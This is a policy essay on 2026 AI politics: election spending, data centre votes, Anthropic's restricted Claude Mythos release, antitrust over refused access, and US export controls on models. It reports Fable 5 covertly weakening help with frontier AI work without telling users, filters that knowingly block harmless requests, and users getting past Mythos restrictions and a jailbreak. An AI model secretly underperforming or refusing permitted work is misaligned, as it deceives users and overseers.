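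Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and had reached $140 million by the following April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

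Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's gift may still increase election spending, since a group whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

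The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Bores warned that the attack would deter other legislators from regulating AI. His fear is reasonable, because these committees were modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who opposed its preferred rules and rewarding its allies.

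Public First spent about $15 million for Bores, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. With other groups' spending, Fortune (2026) put the total in his favour at $19 million. On 23 June he came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The result gives politicians little reason to think that either side's money decides elections, because Public First's candidate lost despite its larger spending and Leading the Future got a nominee with the same AI policy as the candidate it opposed.

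Both networks were more cautious in the autumn. Sledge, working from federal election records, found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum in such a race was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent in South Carolina supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

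Spending on safe seats makes a committee look more influential than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how cryptocurrency committees have raised their success rate by making small donations to candidates who were certain to win. Candidates backed by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee, won 86 of 93 races in 2026, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. More than two thirds of the two industries' $250 million came from cryptocurrency, so the combined record is weaker evidence about AI money than it seems.

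Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, spent far more than any of these committees. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reported estimates of around $445 million, but he has many political interests besides AI. His candidate in Texas lost as well.

Stan notes that most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. These losses don't show that the money was useless, because this was a terrible year for Republicans and many of these candidates would have lost with any amount of advertising.

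### How far it was a vote against AI

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive, runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple helped to fund at its start. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Let's not confuse an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". He added that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data centre bans won more often than those who supported them.

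The scale of the Democratic victory supports him. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, they gained at least seven Senate seats, including those in Kansas and Maine, and won the governorships of Iowa and Nevada as well as the three in the data centre states. With a swing that large, they might have won Ohio and Georgia even if data centres had not been an issue. Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both grew more sceptical of data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

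Kovacevich's comparison of governors is weaker. Democrats who opposed bans may have been running in friendlier states than Texas, where Hinojosa ran. Candidates can also oppose a ban and still want the industry to pay more for its electricity, so their victories do not show that voters were content with the existing rules.

Landymore replied to Kovacevich that the 41 local contests were evidence enough. They are hard to explain as votes against Trump, who was not on the ballot in any of them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centres. But a vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote against AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a noisy building that may raise their electricity bill.

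Polls differed widely on how much AI and data centres influenced the vote. When Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026), citing Time, reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a "major" factor in their choice for Congress. Both results can be true, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Someone who voted chiefly over the cost of living, but also blamed data centres for part of their electricity bill, could be counted in the exit poll's 56% but not in Cygnal's 1%. The exit poll figure does not show which side those voters took.

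When Cygnal, a Republican pollster, asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The question assumed a crackdown on some industry, so the answers are better evidence of which industries people resent than of how much regulation they want. Still, a Republican pollster had no obvious reason to exaggerate this resentment. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less anger about anything specific in AI than a feeling that life was speeding up and slipping out of people's control. He also met young union members in Michigan who feared for their careers, though employment figures show much less harm than they feared.

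Some Democrats made AI policy itself an issue. Their groups ran advertisements in swing districts against Republicans who had voted in 2025 for the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate later struck out. Curi reports that challengers unseated Republicans in four states with such districts. The wave makes it impossible to say how many votes the advertisements won, but campaigns do not usually pay for attacks they expect voters to ignore. Dislike of rich technology executives was not enough to carry every measure that targeted them. A California proposal for a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth appeared headed for defeat the morning after the election.

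AI therefore did not decide control of Congress, and the local votes are good evidence only about data centres. But the election suggests that a politician in a close race now takes a risk by appearing to side with the AI companies, which was much less clear when Cruz proposed his ban on state AI laws.

### Calls for a national moratorium

The results encouraged people who want to stop construction everywhere. On 11 November Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centres. Some leading House Democrats also called for one, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee. Mamo, though he works for Democrats, thought a national ban would be a mistake because some parts of the country want the investment.

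According to Politico, which Mathis quotes, state restrictions are more likely to raise the industry's costs than to halt it. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon could move their projects to states with fewer rules. A national moratorium would prevent this and give Congress time to decide who should pay for new power lines. It would also favour companies that already have data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could charge more for compute as demand rose, and new AI developers would have to rent from them because they could not build their own. Local residents might welcome the pause, but anyone mainly concerned that a few companies control AI has reason to be wary of it.

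## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the general public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, the company let selected organisations use it to repair their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Residents can vote on a data centre, but voters had no comparable say over who could use the model.

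Claude Mythos's ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. A company that maintains such software can fix a flaw and send everyone an update, but a criminal who finds it first can use it against everyone who has not yet updated.

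### Whom Anthropic admitted

Anthropic named eleven partners: nine technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. People who maintain open-source software could apply for access. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

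On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the criteria for membership more fully. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some of the new members came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

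Granting access according to how many people an attack could affect favours the makers of widely used software over the organisations that run it. A single hospital would rarely qualify, but it would benefit when its large suppliers fixed their products. It would benefit much less if it relied on specialised software from a small supplier that also did not qualify.

### One model under two names

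On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts at distillation went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which cheaply copies much of the original's ability. Users saw a notice whenever a request was switched, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity limits. Anthropic admitted that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

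In August, Anthropic gave more people indirect access to Mythos 5 by running it inside Claude Security, its tool for scanning customers' code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model instructions, so a criminal has little chance to misuse it. Anthropic said security companies would soon be able to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

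On 6 October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with a programme whose rules are public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
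| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for a model that Anthropic reserved for about fifty organisations in April. Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it may withdraw that access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules provide no appeal to anyone else.

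### OpenAI's version

OpenAI at first took a different approach, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to thousands of developers in April, as Neowin reported. Its next such model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to fewer people, in a limited preview that opened on 7 May for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user asks for working attack code for a known flaw to check that a repair holds, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for vetted defenders writes the code but will not run it against a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

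OpenAI tells customers that a purchase does not guarantee access. It bars approved customers from reselling access or building it into anything they offer their own customers. Anthropic's October rules are looser on this point because a security firm can seek separate approval to use the model in its work for clients.

### What the head start was worth

Anthropic argued that defenders needed time. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, including organisations without access to Mythos, which is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic favoured a few large companies. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed, and Anthropic acknowledged that the models were finding flaws faster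 than people could check and fix them.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement and kept using the model. A handful of unauthorised users is less dangerous than a public release, but if hobbyists got in on the first day, a hostile intelligence service might have too.

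Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness and thought it sensible to start with the largest software makers. But they objected that a private company alone decided which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say. They also thought that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the wider research community. Models like Mythos work best on popular software that resembles their training data, and worse on medical devices, factory controls or the systems of a regional bank. An attacker who knows those fields could make up for the model's weakness, while the specialists who might defend those systems had no access to it. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and paid access for academics.

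Critics also doubted that outsiders could judge the danger. Anthropic had published Mythos's successes but not how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. This is limited evidence that those models match Mythos, because a flaw is easier to find after someone else has described it. The charge of exaggeration also undercuts the charge of favouritism. Anthropic's choice of members mattered a great deal if Mythos was as far ahead as the company said, but the excluded firms lost little if smaller public models could do the same work.

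Some members stood to gain commercially, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products and had the model months before most of their competitors. ABI Research, a technology research firm, considered the selection practical but thought it would entrench the advantages of companies that were already powerful. Elisity, a security company, later used its admission in its marketing, advertising itself as the first in its line of business to announce that Anthropic had verified it. The April list also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are suppliers to Anthropic and investors in it.

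A neutral body would probably have picked most of the same companies, because their software runs on most of the world's computers. But no such body existed, so nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it had turned away an equally deserving applicant without good reason. The model's danger justified limiting access for some months, but it did not justify letting the seller alone decide who qualified. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually run this kind of work.

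### Security, capacity and competition

A company may refuse a customer because it fears misuse, is short of compute, or competes with the customer. Whatever the motive, it has reason to cite security, which sounds better than the alternatives. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would end the refusal. If the concern is security, the applicant can gain access by proving who it is and protecting its systems. If the company is short of compute, the refusal ends when it gets more chips, and until then it can ration access by price or by a queue. If the company wants to hinder a competitor, the refusal lasts as long as the two compete, however trustworthy the customer is and whatever it offers to pay.

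Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published a week after the company announced Mythos, reported complaints that Claude's performance had declined and speculation that Anthropic could not serve all its new customers. In June Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay separately to use it until the company had enough capacity.

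However, the shortage cannot explain why Mythos 5 remained restricted. It is the same model as Fable 5 and had the same price, so customers switching between them would use about the same amount of compute. Anthropic had also justified the April restriction on security grounds alone.

Capacity may matter more in future. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that a software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, whereas every additional user of an AI model takes up chips. Leicht expects developers to become more selective about whom they serve, which would disadvantage small firms and countries outside the United States even if nobody intends to exclude them.

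### Limits on building competing models

The clearest case of a limit aimed at competitors was in Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but did not promise to remove them.

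Some reports made the limits sound broader than they were. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* described them as applying to customers who were building their own AI software or hardware. The passage quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) concerns work such as setting up the initial training of a large model, linking thousands of chips to train it, or designing AI chips. The limits did not affect a firm putting a chatbot on its website, though developers feared that Anthropic would later extend them to ordinary AI applications.

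Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The usual defence of such terms is that a developer cannot recover billions in research spending if others can distill its model within months, and that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. This is a reasonable case for banning distillation, but Fable 5 had a separate filter for that. The case does not apply to a university group that asks Claude for help with its training software, because the group is not copying Claude.

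Anthropic said the new limits would avoid speeding up the companies most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would advance just as before and Anthropic's lead would grow. That objection is hard to answer on safety grounds, because slowing every developer might reduce the risk, but exempting one mostly helps that company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The episode is a poor guide to the Mythos restriction, though, because Anthropic gave Mythos to Google, which develops competing models.

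### Figma and Cursor

Figma, which makes design software, used to be close to Anthropic. On 14 April 2026 Mike Krieger, a senior Anthropic executive, resigned from Figma's board. Three days later Anthropic launched Claude Design, which appeared to compete with Figma's product. *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026) reported that Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, told a private event on 20 April that Anthropic was "not consistently candid".

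The story spread after 11 June, when The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported growing fear among customers. According to The Decoder's account of that article, Anthropic had invited Figma and Canva to partner on Claude Design, then added features that competed with their products just before the launch.

The complaint is that Anthropic learned about its partners' business as their supplier and then began competing with them. Anthropic has warned its own investors that the cloud companies supplying it could do the same. Neither report accuses Anthropic of refusing to sell Figma its models, and customers gain from having another design tool. The harm would be greater if Anthropic kept its best models for its own products. The investor Martin Casado predicted in April that soon only the companies that develop the most powerful models would have access to them,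 though he sits on the board of Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Some start-up founders have reacted by moving their spending to cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026).

SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and withheld its future models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had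 broken a contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years while selling a competing coding tool, Codex, so it had no general objection to serving a competitor. The difference was Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, which has a record of breaking terms and also develops competing models. OpenAI named no conditions under which Cursor could keep its access. This suggests that it refused because SpaceX is a competitor, although it might have seen no point in asking SpaceX for more promises if it distrusted the company.

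Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Yet it kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX's ownership. The research firm IDC (2026) considers Anthropic's need for SpaceX's compute a plausible reason. If so, a customer's access can depend on what its owner can offer the supplier. European law would not have helped Cursor keep its access to OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave, not customers whose provider drops them.

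### What a refused security firm would have to prove

Suppose two firms test companies' defences by attacking them with permission. Alder has sixty staff and an accreditation from CREST, an industry body. Birch has five staff, opened eight months ago and has no accreditation. Both apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts an accreditation as proof of a testing firm's standing, so it admits Alder and later approves its use of the model for clients. A small firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, so Anthropic refuses Birch. Alder now needs three days for a test that takes Birch three weeks, and Birch loses half its clients.

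Birch could sue under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolising a market, but losing clients would not be enough to win. *Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, explains that courts start from the rule that even a monopolist may choose whom it deals with.

Birch would have to define a market, show that Anthropic had monopoly power in it, and show harm to competition among testing firms in general. "Access to Claude Mythos" would probably not qualify as a market, because GPT-5.5-Cyber or another model might serve Birch as well. In February 2026, a New York court strictly applied the requirement to show harm to competition. The makers of David protein bars had bought the only producer of a fat substitute and stopped selling it to three other food companies. The companies lost the case because they had not defined the markets for their own products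 or shown that competition in them would suffer. They had been cut off from the only source of an ingredient, so Birch could hardly win over access to one AI model among several.

Next, Birch would need an exception to the rule that companies may choose their customers. The best known comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of a resort's four ski mountains ended a long-standing joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. To qualify, an excluded firm must normally show that the monopolist broke off an earlier, profitable relationship. Birch never had access to Mythos, so it has no such relationship. Cursor's relationship with Anthropic, which lasted nearly four years, would come closer, but Cursor could still buy models from Anthropic.

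Another possible exception covers an essential facility, something competitors cannot do without. The doctrine dates to a 1912 Supreme Court ruling on railway bridges across the Mississippi, according to Competition Policy International's *Essential Facilities* (2023). In January 2026 a federal appeals court appeared to treat the doctrine as still available, though the developer who brought the case lost. Apple had stopped sharing heart-rate data with the developer's app after adding a similar feature. Wong-Ervin and her colleagues, who dislike the doctrine, argue that determined competitors usually find a way around such a facility, especially where technology changes quickly.

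Birch would also struggle to explain what Anthropic gained, since Anthropic does not stage attacks for clients and has no obvious reason to prefer Alder. The case would be stronger if Birch sold a code scanner that competed with Claude Security. Anthropic's own scanner had Mythos 5 in August, while its partners were still waiting to add it to theirs. If Anthropic refused Birch even though it met every published requirement, but approved similar firms whose products did not compete with Anthropic's, the security explanation would look like a pretext. Internal messages about protecting Claude Security's sales would help Birch most. Michael Kades, speaking as a Justice Department antitrust official, said that a refusal intended to create or maintain a monopoly may break the law and that many kinds of evidence can prove it.

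If Anthropic gave Birch access to Mythos on the condition that Birch buy no models from OpenAI, Birch would have a different kind of claim, because courts judge restrictions on customers more strictly than refusals to deal. *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* (Koenig, 2025) lists Apple, Google and Live Nation among the companies that failed to persuade judges to treat complaints about locking in customers as mere refusals to deal.

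Lawyers disagree about how likely a firm is to win an antitrust claim over a plain refusal to deal. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, points to more favourable rulings in *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), including a 2020 decision in which an appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that such claims were dead. But Erik Hovenkamp wrote in the Yale Law Journal that the current test is "virtually impossible to satisfy". On these facts, Birch would be better off waiting four months, getting two of its testers certified and applying again with a report from a recent job.

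## How the US government controlled models it did not own

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos. By June the US government was making such decisions too, although it owned no part of Anthropic and Congress had passed no general law on AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which thought Anthropic was giving too many people access, used an export rule to force the company's two newest models off the market. By then the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic for months because it thought the company was withholding too much from the military.

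### The June executive order

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, to use a classified test to decide which models are so capable in cybersecurity that they count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Ordinary customers could wait longer, because the 30 days cover only the period before the release to partners. Another clause states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

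That clause addressed some objectors' fear that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Objections had nearly stopped the order. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

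The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Agencies had until 1 August to settle the details. The voluntary framework did not yet exist when officials became worried about an Anthropic model ten days after the signing, so Commerce used a different power.

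### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

American companies need a licence to send certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually lists the goods that need one, but it may also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, saying that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the bureau had sent Nvidia such letters about selling its products to China.

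Anthropic received such a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

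The rule reaches people inside the United States through what the law calls a deemed export. If a laboratory in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as sending them to China. Lutnick applied the same idea to using a model. On his reading, a Canadian nurse working in Chicago on a temporary visa would cause an export to Canada by asking Fable 5 a question. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users. The company could therefore obey only by switching both models off for everyone.

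Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government acted because someone had shown it a jailbreak, a way around the model's safety filters. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws this exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It also said that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government has not published any evidence against its account.

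The warning apparently came from Amazon. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) mentions a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, which makes a malicious report unlikely, though it also sells competing models.

Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and a customer who types a question sees an answer but not the model's parameters or code. The bureau itself has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he restricted foreigners from every country.

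The government's best reply is that if a Chinese developer could copy much of Fable 5's ability by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then giving out answers begins to resemble giving out the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat the release of finished software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has suggested that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That might justify blocking some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

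A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. Both models were available again by 1 July. The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the government could make the same argument again with no ruling against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

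Anthropic made commitments to the government in return for getting its models back. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Temporary controls can therefore produce lasting commitments that the public never sees.

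### Customers and governments abroad

The practical damage was probably modest for most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The damage would have been far worse if the letter had covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems had more to lose. Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to many more organisations, including foreign ones, ten days before the letter. On 1 June, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement for access to Mythos, PPC Land reported. Axios reported that some allies' cyber defences suffered from the loss. Schneider passed on a complaint that Canadians could no longer use the models, while the chips used to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

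These customers learned that their access depended on an official in Washington as well as on Anthropic. A foreign bank that has bought an American chip can go on using it after a new export rule, but a bank that rents a model over the internet loses it when the supplier switches it off. Tech Policy Press argued that few foreign businesses would rely heavily on models that could be "unplugged overnight", and that few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI for them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, described a wider change in which governments and companies were beginning to treat access to models as a security matter, which took the question of access out of open politics.

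A foreign customer can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or by running an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off remotely. Neither option fully replaces Mythos 5 for defending software, because the customer wants the best model available before attackers have it. The leading open-weight models are also Chinese, so European or Indian firms that switched to them would depend on China instead of the United States, though less heavily, because they would hold their own copy. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers.

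The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the controls because they kept the models from adversaries such as China. The controls did that, but they also kept the models from Canada and from Americans. The Commerce Department could instead have ordered Anthropic to block users in listed countries by location. This narrower order would have protected less, since spies could still have connected through a third country, but officials never explained why the extra protection justified a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the shutdown on the lack of a standard way to assess a model's risks and of remedies in proportion to them.

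### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, which it said had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at this left-leaning think tank, wrote that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He used the same label that October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced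 its limited release.

It helps to compare the two cases with a real licensing system, such as the one for new medicines.

| | New medicine | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Before sale | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Why the company obeys | A statute | A letter threatening penalties | A request |
| Published standard | Yes | None | None |
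| How the restriction ends | Approval, or a refusal the company can challenge | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | The administration approved a broad launch after 12 days |

The strongest evidence for Conner's claim is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI delayed even though no law or order prevented its sale. The government had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to delay without receiving a letter of its own. Just Security, another legal website, had argued that the courts would quickly block any permit system without a basis in statute. That is probably true of a formal system, but a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that wants government contracts has little reason to sue over a 12-day delay.

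The word "system" is harder to justify. Two interventions in one month show that officials can hold up a release, not that every developer must now ask permission. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October, Conner still listed as unanswered the questions of which models it covered, who had seen it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. If the answers are reassuring, the White House could easily show that by releasing the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the legal group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain it.

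The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because attackers could use a list of the attacks that officials try on a model. It could publish the rest of the framework, including who makes the decision, how long they may take and how a company can appeal, without helping attackers.

The order also gave officials a say in which "trusted partners" get a model first, a decision that Anthropic had made alone in April. By October, a small security firm that Anthropic turned away could consult published criteria, but a firm that the government leaves off its list may not know the list exists.

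### The dispute over military use

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making each decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed.

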